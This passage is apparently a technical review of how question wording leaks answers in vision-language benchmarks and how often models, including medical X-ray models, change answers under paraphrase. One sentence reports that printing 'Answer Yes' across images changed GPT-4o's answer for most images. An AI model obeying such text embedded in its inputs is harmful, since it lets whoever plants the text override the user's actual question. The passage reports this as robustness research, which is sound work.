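Researchers can train a classifier to predict the answer from the question's text alone. It can combine many weak cues without anyone having to list them. They then test it on questions left out of its training, since it may have memorised the others. If it scores well above what always giving the most common answer would score, the wording helps predict the answer. A model trained on only part of the input is called a partial-input probe.

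He and Chen (2026), in *From Knowing to Abstaining*, trained a probe to predict whether a question was answerable from its image. The probe was a small network that received a vision-language model's internal representation of the question and answer options, computed without the image. It was right 99.84% of the time on one part of the MM-UPD benchmark, because the benchmark's designers had made questions unanswerable by removing answer options. On another part, where they had paired questions with the wrong images, it was right 50.01% of the time, which is chance.

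*Beyond Leaderboards* (2020), a survey of ways to expose weaknesses in language datasets, points out that a classifier's good score does not reveal which cue it found. In the MM-UPD case, comparing the parts of the benchmark made the cause easy to guess, but a dataset with a single source offers no such hint.

### The Test-set Stress-Test

Brown, Yang and colleagues at New York University developed the idea into a full procedure in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*. Their Test-set Stress-Test measures how much a text-only model can learn from a benchmark's own questions and answers. It has four steps:

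1. Divide the test set at random into five parts, or folds.
2. Train a language model, Qwen2-7B, on the questions, answer options and correct answers in four of the folds, without any images.
3. Test it on the fifth fold, and repeat until every question has a score from a model that did not train on it.
4. Subtract the score of the same model before any of this training, known as its zero-shot score.

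For a multiple-choice question x, the bias score s(x) is the probability that the trained model gives to the correct option. For a numerical question, it measures how close the model's answer is to the correct number. The benchmark's score is the average of s(x) over all questions. Subtracting the zero-shot score leaves the gain from training on the test set. An ordinary blind test measures only how well the model does without that training.

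| Benchmark | Zero-shot score | After training on the other folds | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | 17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | 13.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | 5.4 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | 4.1 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

VSI-Bench and CV-Bench, which had the largest gains, use questions generated from templates. In CV-Bench's questions about which of two objects is closer, books are the correct answer in 60 of the 64 that mention them, while a bookcase is the correct answer in none of the 42 that mention one. A model can learn these patterns from text without learning anything about depth.

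MMMU tests specialist knowledge in many subjects. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, correctly answered 52.3% of its multiple-choice questions without the images, yet training on the other folds hardly helped Qwen2-7B. Brown and colleagues conclude that models answer MMMU questions without images mostly by using knowledge acquired in pretraining. However, the measured gain from training depends on the scoring method, and on MMMU it is 5.4 points when the researchers count how often the model's top choice was correct instead of averaging probabilities. The CV-Bench gain varied between about 13 and 18 points when they repeated the procedure.

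MMStar served as a control because its designers had removed questions that language models could answer without the image. Its zero-shot score was close to the 25.5 for VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions, but training raised the VSI-Bench score by 13.6 points and the MMStar score by only 5.4. The zero-shot scores alone would have made the two look equally sound. MMStar has problems too. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) reports that on 303 of MMStar's 1,500 questions, three vision-language models were collectively as accurate without the image as with it, though that count could include questions they got wrong both with and without the image.

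Random folds can exaggerate what a model learns about wording, because questions about the same scene may be in both the training and test folds. Keeping each scene in a single fold lowered the VSI-Bench gain only from 17.9 to 17.0 points, so shared scenes explain little of the gain.

### A faster version that shows its cues

Brown and colleagues also built a version with a random forest, a collection of decision trees that trains in seconds on an ordinary processor. Its inputs are features that people designed for each type of question, such as the object mentioned and the average size of that kind of object in the training folds. The forest scored 43.0% on VSI-Bench, while always giving the most frequent answer to each type of question scored 34.0%. Keeping all questions about a scene in the same fold reduced the forest's score to 38.8%.

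The forest's advantage is that researchers can see which features it relies on. For questions about an object's size, the average logarithm of the size for that category accounted for 97% of the total feature importance. Dishwashers in the benchmark averaged 90.4 cm with a standard deviation of 3.4 cm, so knowing that a question is about a dishwasher is almost enough to answer it. Ceiling lights averaged 71.8 cm with a standard deviation of 55.8 cm, so guessing from the category is much less effective.

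Features based on earlier answers can leak the answer the forest is supposed to predict. To check for this, the researchers suggest shuffling the correct answers in the held-out fold, which should leave all of that fold's features unchanged.

### Removing the most predictable questions

Iterative Bias Pruning removes a batch of questions with the highest bias scores, recalculates the scores for the rest, and repeats. It recalculates the scores because each removal changes which of the remaining answers are predictable.

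Removing any questions changes a benchmark, so Brown and colleagues compared each method with removing the same number of questions at random. They used LLaVA-Video-7B, fine-tuned on training questions from the same templates, and measured the gap between its scores with and without the video. A wider gap means that the remaining questions depend more on what the video shows. On the full VSI-Bench, the gap was 12.4 points.

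Pruning within each question type, which removed 54% of the questions, widened the gap to between 14.1 and 14.7 points, while random removal left it at 12.2 to 12.4. Filters that the researchers wrote by hand for each question type widened the gap to 16.7 points at the same removal rate. With these filters, the blind score fell from 44.7% to 32.0%, and the score with video fell from 57.1% to 48.7%. A milder automated pruning, which removed 19.5% of the questions without separating the types, had no measurable effect. On MMMU, removing 100 questions widened another model's gap from 6.7 to 7.5 points, well within the range for random removal.

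These results support pruning where a benchmark has strong regularities, but there is no single correct set of questions to remove. Of the 1,132 questions that the language model or the random forest selected, only 68 were selected by both. The hand-written filters removed 85.7% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2.3% of the easy ones, so the pruned benchmark tests a different mix of skills.

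### Applying the procedure to training data

Brown and colleagues designed the Stress-Test for benchmarks, but one of their experiments shows why it would be useful for training data too. They used VSI-Bench's templates to generate 10,000 questions about other scenes (VSI-Train-10k) and fine-tuned LLaVA-Video-7B on them. The model's score on VSI-Bench rose by 20.4 points with video and by 18.8 points without it. Most of the apparent progress in spatial understanding could therefore have come from the wording. The two gains may not have come from the same questions, so the experiment doesn't prove that the model ignored the video when it had one.

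To audit a training set, one would divide it into folds, train a text-only model on all but one of them, and score each example in the remaining fold by the probability the model gives the correct option. For answers longer than a word, the score could instead be the average log-probability per token. All questions about one image or patient should go in the same fold. Questions with identical wording should be spread across folds so that the model can learn which answer usually accompanies a wording, since that is the correlation the audit is meant to find.

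The procedure takes a manageable amount of computing time. It took 36 minutes on one high-end graphics processor for VSI-Bench's 5,130 questions. At that rate, the 665,000 examples in LLaVA-665K would take about 78 hours, or longer if the answers are long. A random sample would be enough to estimate the overall score.

He and Chen used a related method to build a dataset. They trained a question-only probe on the training portion of 30,386 candidate questions, removed the questions whose labels it could predict, and kept 8,357. After further checks, a new probe scored 48.22% on the final test set, slightly below chance. That is encouraging, but the new probe was the same kind as the one used for filtering, so a different kind might still find a cue.

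Pruning a training set by bias score can also reverse a correlation, because the examples that fit the cue score highest, and removing them leaves the exceptions. Suppose 90 of 100 formally worded questions about cardiomegaly have the answer "no" and 10 have "yes". Removing 80 of the "no" examples balances the group, but removing all 90 leaves only "yes" answers.

A quicker check, which needs no training, is to find the questions an existing model can already answer from text alone. According to *Watch Before You Answer*, Qwen2.5-VL-7B correctly answered 51.6% of the 263,071 questions in the Video-R1-260K training set at least once in ten attempts without visual input. This standard is lenient because ten random guesses among four options would include the correct one 94% of the time. *From Accuracy to Visual Dependence* (2026), which concerns traffic videos, proposes a stricter score for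 each question. It combines how confidently text-only models answer correctly with how much the video raises the probability of the correct answer. Neither method shows what a model would learn from training on the data.

### What a text-only probe can't show

A dataset can contain spurious correlations even if a text-only probe performs near chance on it. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) demonstrated this in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* by adding a code word to each sentence in SNLI, chosen so that the two words in a pair revealed the label together but not separately. A model given both sentences could score 100% without understanding either, but a model given only one could not exploit the code. In a more extreme version, the dataset consisted only of the nine pairs of code words, and a model given one word from each pair could do no better than chance.

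Question wording that doesn't predict the answer by itself could still predict it when combined with an image feature. Suppose some chest X-rays carry a marker from a portable scanner. The answer is "yes" when a formal question accompanies a marked image or a casual question accompanies an unmarked one, and "no" otherwise. The wording and the marker together give the answer every time, whatever the lungs look like. Dancette and colleagues found less extreme cases in real data, such as a rule combining "what sport" with a racket.

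Feng and colleagues also found a natural example in SNLI. A model that received only the second sentence of each pair was right 70.10% of the time. Adding the last noun of the first sentence, which would seldom help a person, raised this to 74.6%, so the model could now solve about 15% of the examples that had seemed to need the whole input. A probe can also fail because it is too weak, which is why Brown and colleagues describe their score as a lower bound.

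When a model succeeds with only part of the input, it shows that a cue exists, but a model trained on the full input may not use that cue. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, took 600 sentence examples that simple models could mostly solve from cues and edited the context to change the correct label. A model trained on full inputs was right for 75% to 90% of the edited examples in seven of the eight groups, so it had clearly learned to use the context despite training data full of cues. But it scored only 42% in the eighth group, where the edit changed the label from "neither" to "follows", so the title overstates the results.

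*Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues, 2023) compared the accuracy of probes that see only part of the input with the behavior of models trained on the full input, across ten datasets. In reading comprehension, the probes beat always guessing the most common answer by 32 to 71 points. Yet the full models changed their answers more than 95% of the time when the researchers replaced the part the probes hadn't seen. In MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, the probes also did well, but the full models often didn't react to the replacement. The strength of a cue in the data is therefore a poor guide to whether a model relies on it.

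Testing whether a trained model relies on a cue requires changing that cue in the model's input. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), a study of language models that judge where other AI systems went wrong, moves a cue while leaving the error in place. Any change in the judge's answer must then come from moving the cue.

### Separating phrasing from topic

A text-only classifier's score reflects both what the questions are about and how they are phrased. Looking at phrasing alone doesn't separate the two, because people may phrase questions about different topics differently. For example, suppose a dataset has 1,000 questions about pleural effusion, of which 30% have the answer "yes", and 1,000 about pneumothorax, of which 2% do. If 90% of the pneumothorax questions are formal but only 10% of the effusion questions are, the answer is "yes" for 4.8% of formal questions and 27.2% of casual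 ones. Tone then appears to predict the answer, even if it makes no difference within either topic.

The reverse can also happen, with a strong form cue disappearing from the totals:

| | Formal questions with answer "yes" | Casual questions with answer "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiomegaly | 10 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Pneumothorax | 90 of 100 | 10 of 100 |

Half of the answers are "yes" for each finding and for each tone, so testing either one separately shows no correlation with the answer. But a model that uses both can answer 90% of the questions correctly without an image.

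The solution is to hold the topic fixed and vary the phrasing. Within each finding, one compares how often "yes" is correct for each way of asking. The information that the form F gives about the answer A, once the topic T is known, is

I(A; F | T) = H(A | T) − H(A | T, F)

This is zero in the effusion and pneumothorax example, where tone makes no difference within a topic. In the table it is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. For a large dataset, researchers can estimate it by training one classifier on only the name of the finding and another on both the name and the wording, then comparing their losses on held-out questions.

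Finding the correlations requires a way to classify phrasings. Shaib and colleagues represent a sentence's form as a sequence of parts of speech, so that "Where is Paris located?" becomes an adverb, a verb, a proper noun and another verb. They look for sequences that are much more common in one subject area than in the dataset as a whole. Software can label the parts of speech automatically. But two questions with the same grammar can still differ in formality, length or vocabulary, so each of these needs a separate check.

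*CausalFlip* (Wang, Zhu and Li, 2026) shows how to prevent such a cue when writing a dataset. This text-only benchmark uses fixed templates to ask yes/no questions about causes and effects. In one part, an event Z causes both X and Y, so the answer to "Will the increase of X cause Y during Z?" is always "no", and the answer to "Will Z cause the increase of X and Y?" is always "yes". With only these cases, a model could answer from the template alone, so the researchers added an equal number of cases with different causal relationships, for which the answers are reversed. They also wrote a second version of each template. The equivalent for chest X-rays would be equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers for every combination of finding and phrasing.

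Someone has to decide which questions share a topic. If "pneumothorax" and "collapsed lung" count as separate findings, a difference between their answers will seem to come from the questions' content rather than their wording, and a check within each finding will miss the correlation. Grouping the two terms by clinical meaning shows that the answer depends on which name the question uses.

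## How often do answers change when the input is altered but the right answer is not?

In most recent tests, vision-language models change their answers for about 5% to 20% of rewordings, and a few medical models do so much more often. However, one research group reported rates from 0.16% to 74% for the same model, depending on how it counted changes and which questions it used.

### Counting pairs or counting questions

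A flip is a change in the model's answer when the question is paraphrased but the image stays the same. The pairwise flip rate is the share of question-paraphrase pairs that produce a flip. The per-question flip rate is the share of questions with at least one paraphrase that produces a flip.

Suppose 100 questions have five paraphrases each, which makes 500 pairs, and the model's answer flips on 50 of them. The pairwise rate is 10%. The per-question rate is 10% if the flips all fall on the same ten questions, and 50% if they fall on fifty different ones. If each paraphrase has an independent probability p of causing a flip, the per-question rate for k paraphrases is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 0.1 and k = 5, that is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%.

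| Pairwise rate | 3 paraphrases | 5 paraphrases | 10 paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6% | 10% | 18% |
| 5% | 14% | 23% | 40% |
| 10% | 27% | 41% | 65% |
| 20% | 49% | 67% | 89% |

Flips cluster on certain fragile questions, so they are not quite independent. In the February 2026 version of PSF-Med, Sadanandan and Behzadan report a pairwise flip rate of 4.8% for MedGemma-4B on X-rays from a Boston hospital. If flips were independent, the per-question rates would be 13.7%, 17.9% and 21.8% for questions with three, four and five paraphrases. The actual rates were a little lower, at 12.4%, 15.1% and 18.2%.

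Both rates also depend on which wording counts as the original. Suppose a model answers "yes" to one of six wordings and "no" to the other five. If the "yes" wording is the original, the answer changes for all five paraphrases, but if it is a paraphrase, the answer changes for only one. Comparing every wording with every other avoids this problem, since five of the 15 pairs disagree in either case. When the researchers tried this on 500 questions, the models ranked in the same order as before.

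If a model changes its answer to a yes/no question when the right answer stays the same, one of its two answers must be wrong. If this happens in 10% of pairs of answers, at least 5% of all the answers are wrong. Researchers can calculate this minimum without knowing the correct answers.

### What counts as a paraphrase

A flip is a fault only if both questions have the same correct answer. "Can you rule out a pleural effusion?" is not a paraphrase of "Is there a pleural effusion?". If the X-ray clearly shows an effusion, the correct answers are "no" to the first and "yes" to the second, so counting the change as a fault would penalise a model for answering correctly. The questions are not exact opposites either, because a careful reader might answer "no" to both if the image is too poor to tell.

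PSF-Med tried to exclude paraphrases that changed a question's meaning. It used GPT-4 to write three to five paraphrases of each question by swapping synonyms, rearranging clauses, changing the formality or adding words such as "any". It then used BioClinicalBERT, a language model trained on clinical text, to convert each question and paraphrase into lists of numbers, and kept only pairs whose lists had a cosine similarity above 0.90, where 1 is the maximum. This threshold was chosen after two people judged 100 pairs, with 94% agreement. Pairs above 0.90 seemed equivalent to them, while those below 0.85 often differed in meaning.

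Similarity alone is a weak safeguard, because "Is there an effusion?" and "Is there no effusion?" share nearly all their words. The researchers therefore also searched for phrases such as "rule out", "exclude" and "absent", and dropped pairs in which only one question used such a phrase. Subtler changes are harder to catch. For example, the researchers list adding "significant" as a way to vary a question, but this can change the right answer, since a patient with a tiny effusion does not have a significant one.

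The benchmark now also uses GPT-5-mini to check whether two questions are equivalent. According to SAIL Lab, the researchers' laboratory, GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku give the same answer on 91.6% to 94.4% of pairs. Two language models can make the same mistakes, so an audit of 1,200 pairs by clinicians is better evidence, though it covers only about 1% of the benchmark.

Some of the group's experiments still include unsuitable pairs. In *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) tested a version of MedGemma-4B that they had trained to be consistent. Of the 4,251 rewordings, 750 changed the kind of question, as "rule out" does. Leaving these out reduced the number of questions with a flip only from 114 to 107, which suggests that they barely inflate the flip rate. But if those rewordings called for a different answer, a model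 that so rarely changed its answer must have got many of them wrong.

### Flip rates in PSF-Med

The April 2026 version of PSF-Med has 26,850 questions and 92,856 paraphrases, or about 3.5 per question. The X-rays come from MIMIC-CXR in Boston, PadChest in Spain and VinDr-CXR in Vietnam. About 81% of the questions ask whether a finding is present, and most of the rest ask where it is.

Flip rates in the April version range from 3% to 37% across nine medical models and the three collections. The text defines flips per question, but the caption of the main results table describes the rates as per paraphrase. Per-question rates in the February version ranged from 8.1% to 58.2%, but that version covered six models and did not include the Vietnamese X-rays. The lower range in April could come from a different way of counting, stricter filtering of the paraphrases, or the choice of models.

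Flip rates vary widely with the type of rewording. The table combines the number of paraphrases of each type from the April version with flip rates from the February version, which the April version repeats.

| Type of rewording | Share of paraphrases | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping synonyms, such as "pneumothorax" and "collapsed lung" | 28.9% | 7.7% |
| Rearranging the sentence | 23.7% | 8.3% |
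| "Negation pattern", such as "Can X be identified?" for "Is there X?" | 18.0% | 39.4% |
| Changing scope, with words such as "any" | 16.0% | 10.4% |
| Being more or less specific | 13.3% | 7.2% |

On these numbers, negation patterns would cause about half of all flips while making up less than a fifth of the paraphrases. Elsewhere, the researchers put the rate for this type at 25% to 35%. The name is misleading, since the examples they give contain no negation. Another of their examples replaces "Is there X?" with "Is there any sign of X?". A radiologist might reasonably say "yes" to the second on weaker evidence, so some of these flips may reflect a real difference in meaning.

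Sadanandan and Behzadan found a gap of 47 percentage points between the most and least stable models on the Boston X-rays, compared with 32 points between the types of rewording. These figures don't support their conclusion that the phrasing matters more than the choice of model.

### The August 2026 leaderboard

SAIL Lab's public leaderboard, last updated on August 16, 2026, reports pairwise rates only for the 12,791 yes/no questions, which form 49,932 pairs. The table lists these rates beside the per-question rates from February, all as percentages.

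| Model | MIMIC-CXR, per question (February) | PadChest, per question (February) | MIMIC-CXR, pairwise (August) | PadChest, pairwise (August) | VinDr-CXR, pairwise (August) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-27B | 8.1 | 9.9 | 6.4 | 13.9 | 8.1 |
| CheXone | – | – | 8.2 | 12.0 | 11.1 |
| MedGemma-4B | 15.6 | 42.4 | 8.3 | 13.4 | 15.3 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 9.3 | 26.8 | 7.4 | 17.8 | 0.8* |
| CheXagent | 32.6 | 29.2 | – | – | – |
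| LLaVA-Rad | 35.9 | 58.2 | 15.6 | 0.8* | 11.6 |
| RadFM | 55.1 | 58.0 | 13.7 | 32.8 | 54.7 |

The asterisks mark results where the model answered "yes" to more than 98% of the original questions. A model that almost always answers "yes" has little opportunity to flip, so SAIL Lab leaves these two results out of the models' averages. Including the 0.8% result would lower MedGemma-1.5-4B's average to 8.7% and move it into first place, ahead of the current leader, MedGemma-27B, which averages 9.5%.

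RadFM's 54.7% on the Vietnamese X-rays is higher than chance, since a model that answered every question by tossing a coin would disagree with itself on 50% of pairs. Over thousands of pairs, a rate above 50% means that the original questions and their paraphrases systematically pushed RadFM towards different answers.

The laboratory also tested general-purpose models on the 500 hardest questions from each collection. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

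| Model and setting | MIMIC-CXR | PadChest | VinDr-CXR | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, low reasoning | 6.8% | 3.1% | 8.0% | 5.7% (5.1–6.3) |
| GPT-5-mini, low reasoning | 11.2% | 2.4% | 5.1% | 5.9% (5.4–6.5) |
| Claude Opus 5, thinking off | 9.3% | 5.8% | 10.6% | 8.4% (7.7–9.1) |
| Claude Opus 5, adaptive thinking | 7.9% | 7.6% | 13.5% | 9.5% (8.8–10.3) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low reasoning | 8.9% | 3.8% | 17.7% | 9.7% (9.0–10.5) |
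| Claude Haiku 4.5, default | 5.2% | 11.8% | 16.2% | 11.1% (10.4–11.9) |

These questions have about four paraphrases each, so if flips were independent, GPT-5.6 Sol's 9.7% flip rate would mean that about a third of the questions had at least one flip. Stronger models were not reliably more stable. GPT-5-mini flipped less often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and turning on thinking for Claude Opus 5 did not reduce its flips. These rates are not comparable with those of the medical models, which answered the full set of questions.

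Small differences in this table mean little. The intervals appear to treat all pairs as independent, although several pairs share each question, so the true uncertainty is greater. The laboratory excluded answers that its software could not read as "yes" or "no", and Kimi K3 has about 470 fewer pairs than most of the others. The laboratory also lets participants use a vendor's default settings, which often involve some randomness, so a model may change its answer even when the wording stays the same. Asking each question twice would show how many flips arise this way.

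The laboratory also discloses in its protocol notes that earlier scripts had recorded "yes" as the correct answer to every question. This error would have corrupted any accuracy scores based on those recorded answers, but it doesn't directly affect a flip rate, which is measured by comparing two of the model's own answers.

### Why one model has so many flip rates

The group has studied MedGemma-4B more than any other model, and its figures for that model depend heavily on the method. Some come from *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026), which aimed to train the model to flip less. The table gives the rates before that training.

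| Flip rate | Counted by | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.16% | Pair | PSF-Med, in the training paper |
| 4.8% | Pair | MIMIC-CXR, February version |
| 8.3% | Pair | MIMIC-CXR, yes/no questions on the August leaderboard |
| 13.4% | Pair | PadChest, yes/no questions on the August leaderboard |
| 13.6% | Pair | 250 PadChest questions from a balanced set |
| 14.6% | Pair | 158 MIMIC-CXR questions with known answers |
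| 15.6% | Question | MIMIC-CXR, February version |
| 42.4% | Question | PadChest, February version |
| 74% | Question | 861 PadChest questions |

Some of the differences come from how flips are defined. The 4.8% and 15.6% figures count the same answers in two ways. The 42.4% for PadChest is also compatible with the leaderboard's 13.4%. Questions on the leaderboard have 4.3 paraphrases on average, so if flips were independent, a rate of 13.4% per paraphrase would mean that about 46% of questions had at least one flip.

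However, the definition can't explain the 74%, which means that about 637 of the 861 questions had at least one flip. Even if each of them flipped only once, 15% of the 4,251 pairs would have flipped, which is already above the leaderboard's 13.4%, and some questions almost certainly flipped more than once. The researchers call this set a "flip bank", which suggests that they chose questions on which models tend to flip. If so, the 74% is weak evidence about how often answers flip on ordinary questions.

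The 14.6% is also high for a pairwise rate on the Boston X-rays. With only 158 questions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 21%. The researchers also say they chose 200 pairs for evaluation because the model was nearly undecided on them. If the 158 questions come from those pairs, we should expect frequent flips.

The 0.16% figure is the hardest to reconcile with the rest. It amounts to about 147 flips among the roughly 92,000 pairs in the February version, which is close to the 158 clear-cut flips the group collected to analyze the model's internals. The figure may therefore leave out all the less clear cases.

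Other discrepancies must come from changes to the benchmark or the testing procedure. On PadChest, MedGemma-27B had a per-question rate of 9.9% in February but a pairwise rate of 13.9% in August. The pairwise rate could hardly be higher if both were calculated from the same answers. LLaVA-Rad flipped on 58.2% of PadChest questions in February but answered "yes" to nearly all of them in August. The February researchers concluded that larger models are more stable, partly because MedGemma-27B flipped less than a quarter as often as MedGemma-4B on PadChest, but in August the two models' rates there were almost equal.

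### Other tests of medical models

Other groups have also found that medical models are unstable. *Is There Knowledge Left to Extract?* (McLaughlin, Shubin and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 50 X-rays with pneumonia and 50 without. MedGemma answered 56% correctly when the options were "A) Pneumonia B) No Pneumonia", and 75% when the researchers swapped them.

Accuracy can stay the same even when every answer changes. In the same study, LLaVA-Med scored exactly 50% with all six ways of asking about pneumonia. But its F1 score, which measures how well a model finds the positive cases, was 0 when it had to choose between the two options and 67 when it was asked whether pneumonia was present. Together with the 50% accuracy, these scores imply that it answered "no pneumonia" for all 100 images in the first case and "pneumonia" for all 100 in the second.

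Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *What Language Adds, and at What Cost*, found a milder version of this with multiple-choice questions about pathology slides, which show tissue under a microscope. Paraphrasing changed the answers to 8% to 23% of questions across four systems, but had no measurable effect on accuracy. Accuracy can stay the same because some answers change from right to wrong while others change from wrong to right, or from one wrong option to another. Adding a different introductory sentence or a line assigning the model a role raised the share of changed answers to 25%. One of the four systems was a text-only model, so this instability doesn't require an image.

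In *Knowing or Guessing?*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues reworded questions about CT, MRI, X-ray and pathology images. One version of LLaVA-Med answered 79.8% of the closed-ended radiology questions correctly in their original form and 63.9% after rewording. This comparison is less strict than a flip rate because GPT-4o generated new answers along with the new questions. The researchers had GPT-4o check that each new question required only the same medical knowledge as the original, but two such questions can still have different answers.

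### Everyday images

Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, had another language model reword each question about everyday photographs ten times. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model, gave the same answer to every wording for 67% of the questions. Its per-question flip rate of 33% is higher than most of the X-ray results, but a pairwise rate as low as 3.3% could produce it, because a question counts as flipped if any of its ten paraphrases changes the answer.

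The model was right on 85% of the questions it answered consistently and 79% of all questions, which implies about 66% accuracy on the questions where its answer changed. Instability is therefore a useful warning sign, even though many unstable answers are correct.

The researchers also altered the images. In one test they moved each image sideways by up to 16 pixels, wrapping the part that left one edge around to the other. Across five open models, 4% to 8% of these shifts changed the answer, and 11% to 24% of questions had their answer changed by at least one shift. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, two leading commercial models of the time, fell within the same ranges. The changes were concentrated in certain questions much more strongly than in PSF-Med. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 6% of shifts changed the answer. Eight independent shifts at that rate would have affected 39% of questions, but only 17%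 were affected.

Across all 27 alterations, the open models changed their answer at least once on between 23% and 52% of questions. But not all the alterations were harmless. Some tilted the image by 30 degrees, which could change what counts as the top left corner, and others printed an instruction such as "Answer 'Yes'" across the image. Such text changed GPT-4o's answer at least once for 92% of the images.

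*Looks the Same, Answers Differently* (2026) reports higher rates for two newer models. Mild changes such as altered exposure, blur or compression flipped 15% to 58% of Qwen3-VL-8B's answers and 26% to 66% of Gemma-3-12B's. These figures come from sets of examples assembled to test a repair method, so they may not represent ordinary images.

Most of these studies rely on language models to write or check the rewordings. In *Analyzing the Sensitivity of Vision Language Models in Visual Question Answering*, Shah, Balaji and colleagues (2025) instead paid people to answer the altered questions and confirm that the right answer had not changed. They added unnecessary details, such as the colour or position of an object, to 1,000 questions from VQA v2. Accuracy on yes/no and counting questions fell in 17 of 18 combinations of model and type of detail, by up to 13%. Adding detail changes a question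 more than paraphrasing does, but the models often failed to ignore details that people could ignore.

More accurate models are not necessarily more consistent. In *MM-R3*, Chou, Chandhok and colleagues (2025) reworded questions, changed the style of images or hid part of the content, and found that models' accuracy and consistency often diverged.

Older models also had this problem. Tang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Semantic Equivalent Adversarial Data Augmentation for Visual Question Answering*, paraphrased VQA v2 questions by translating them into French and Portuguese and back. A leading model of the time changed its answer on 36.72% of the paraphrases, and its accuracy fell by 10 points. That rate is much higher than most recent pairwise rates, but the comparison is rough, because translation can damage a question and open-ended questions allow many more answers than "yes" and "no".

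### What a flip shows

If a model's answer changes when the question is reworded without changing the right answer, the wording affected the answer for that image, as long as the model's output isn't random. The cause could be a cue in the question's form, a gap in what the training data covers, or an image for which the model gives two or more answers similar probabilities.

A model can change its answer when a question is reworded without having learned any particular shortcut, if the image left its scores for "yes" and "no" close together. In the 158 Boston questions, rewording shifted MedGemma-4B's margin (its score for "yes" minus its score for "no") by an average of 1.63. A shift of that size towards "no" reduces a margin of 5 to 3.37, so the answer stays "yes", but it reduces a margin of 1 to −0.63, so the answer becomes "no".

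Many flips occur when the model's margin is near zero. In the study of predictive entropy, Sadanandan and Behzadan compared questions on which their consistency-trained model flipped with questions on which it didn't. In 82% of random pairs with one question from each group, the model was less certain about the question on which it flipped. Withholding the least certain fifth of the answers cut the per-question flip rate from 12.1% to 5.7%, so uncertainty accounts for a large part of the flips but not all.

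Other changes are too large to be explained by indecision. When asked "Is there pleural effusion?", MedGemma-4B had a margin of 8.75, which is near-total confidence in "yes". When asked "Is pleural fluid present?" about the same X-ray, it had a margin of −0.625, which favors "no". Rosenfeld and colleagues also found that confidence correlated strongly with stability when they altered the image (0.76) but much less when they reworded the question (0.28).

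In PSF-Med, the average correlation between two models' flips was only 0.07. It should be higher if ambiguous X-rays were the main cause, because different models would then flip on the same questions. Different images may be hard for different models, but the low correlation suggests that many flips come from what a particular model has learned rather than from ambiguous X-rays.

The direction of the flips can hint at a form cue. Sadanandan and Behzadan print five examples from MedGemma-4B, and four fit the model's tendency to answer "yes" to casual questions and "no" to formal ones. In the fifth, the model answered "no" to "Does this show atelectasis?" and "yes" to "Is there evidence of lung collapse?". A form cue would produce the overall tendency, but so could a coverage gap if unfamiliar casual wordings pushed the model towards "yes". Jiang and colleagues attribute the failures they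 found to both shortcuts and a lack of varied phrasings. Distinguishing the two causes requires controlling the phrasings in the training data, as in the FlipLens experiment.

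## What happens inside a model when rewording flips its answer?

Rewording a question shifts a model's margin, and the answer flips if the margin crosses zero. Many flips happen because the margin was already small, but some involve a large shift. In MedGemma-4B, one internal feature contributes to these shifts, although the researchers who found it have published conflicting accounts of what it responds to. No study of these flips traces one to a correlation in the training data.

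### Answers close to zero

Predictive entropy measures how undecided a model is. If p is the probability of "yes", which the logistic function gives from the margin, the entropy is

H = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

It peaks at 0.69 when the margin is zero and falls towards zero as the margin grows in either direction. For yes/no questions, it therefore ranks answers by the size of their margins. Calculating it requires only a single run of the model.

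The table shows how quickly the risk of a flip should fall as the margin grows. The last column assumes that the shifts follow a bell curve centred on zero with an average size of 1.63, the figure for MedGemma-4B on the 158 Boston questions.

| Margin | P("yes") | Entropy | Chance that one rewording flips the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.66 | 40% |
| 1 | 73% | 0.58 | 31% |
| 3 | 95% | 0.19 | 7% |
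| 5 | 99.3% | 0.04 | 0.7% |
| 8.75 | 99.98% | 0.002 | 0.001% |

Sadanandan and Behzadan tested how well entropy predicts flips, using the version of MedGemma-4B that they had trained to be consistent. They report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. To draw the curve, one flags every question whose entropy is above a threshold and plots the share of flipping questions flagged against the share of stable questions flagged, for every possible threshold. The area under the curve is 0.5 for a score that does no better than chance and 1 for a perfect one. It also equals the probability that a random flipping question has higher entropy than a random stable one, so the 82% for PadChest is an AUROC of 0.82.

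The AUROC was almost the same on 196 questions from MIMIC-CXR. On PadChest, leaving out rewordings such as "rule out" barely changed it. A fine-tuned version of LLaVA-Rad scored 0.83 on PadChest. The model card *A small, MedGemma-faithful chest-X-ray model* reports an AUROC between 0.92 and 0.97 for FlipLens, using the size of the margin.

These results support the margin account, but the choice of models probably makes it look stronger than it is. In a similar experiment, consistency training cut MedGemma-4B's average shift from 1.63 to 0.33, and when shifts are that small, only answers with margins near zero can flip. A high AUROC also doesn't mean a model is good. LLaVA-Rad scored 0.95 before fine-tuning, when it answered "yes" to 89.6% of the PadChest questions. It seldom flipped, and its few flips were on the questions where it was least certain.

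### A confident answer that flips

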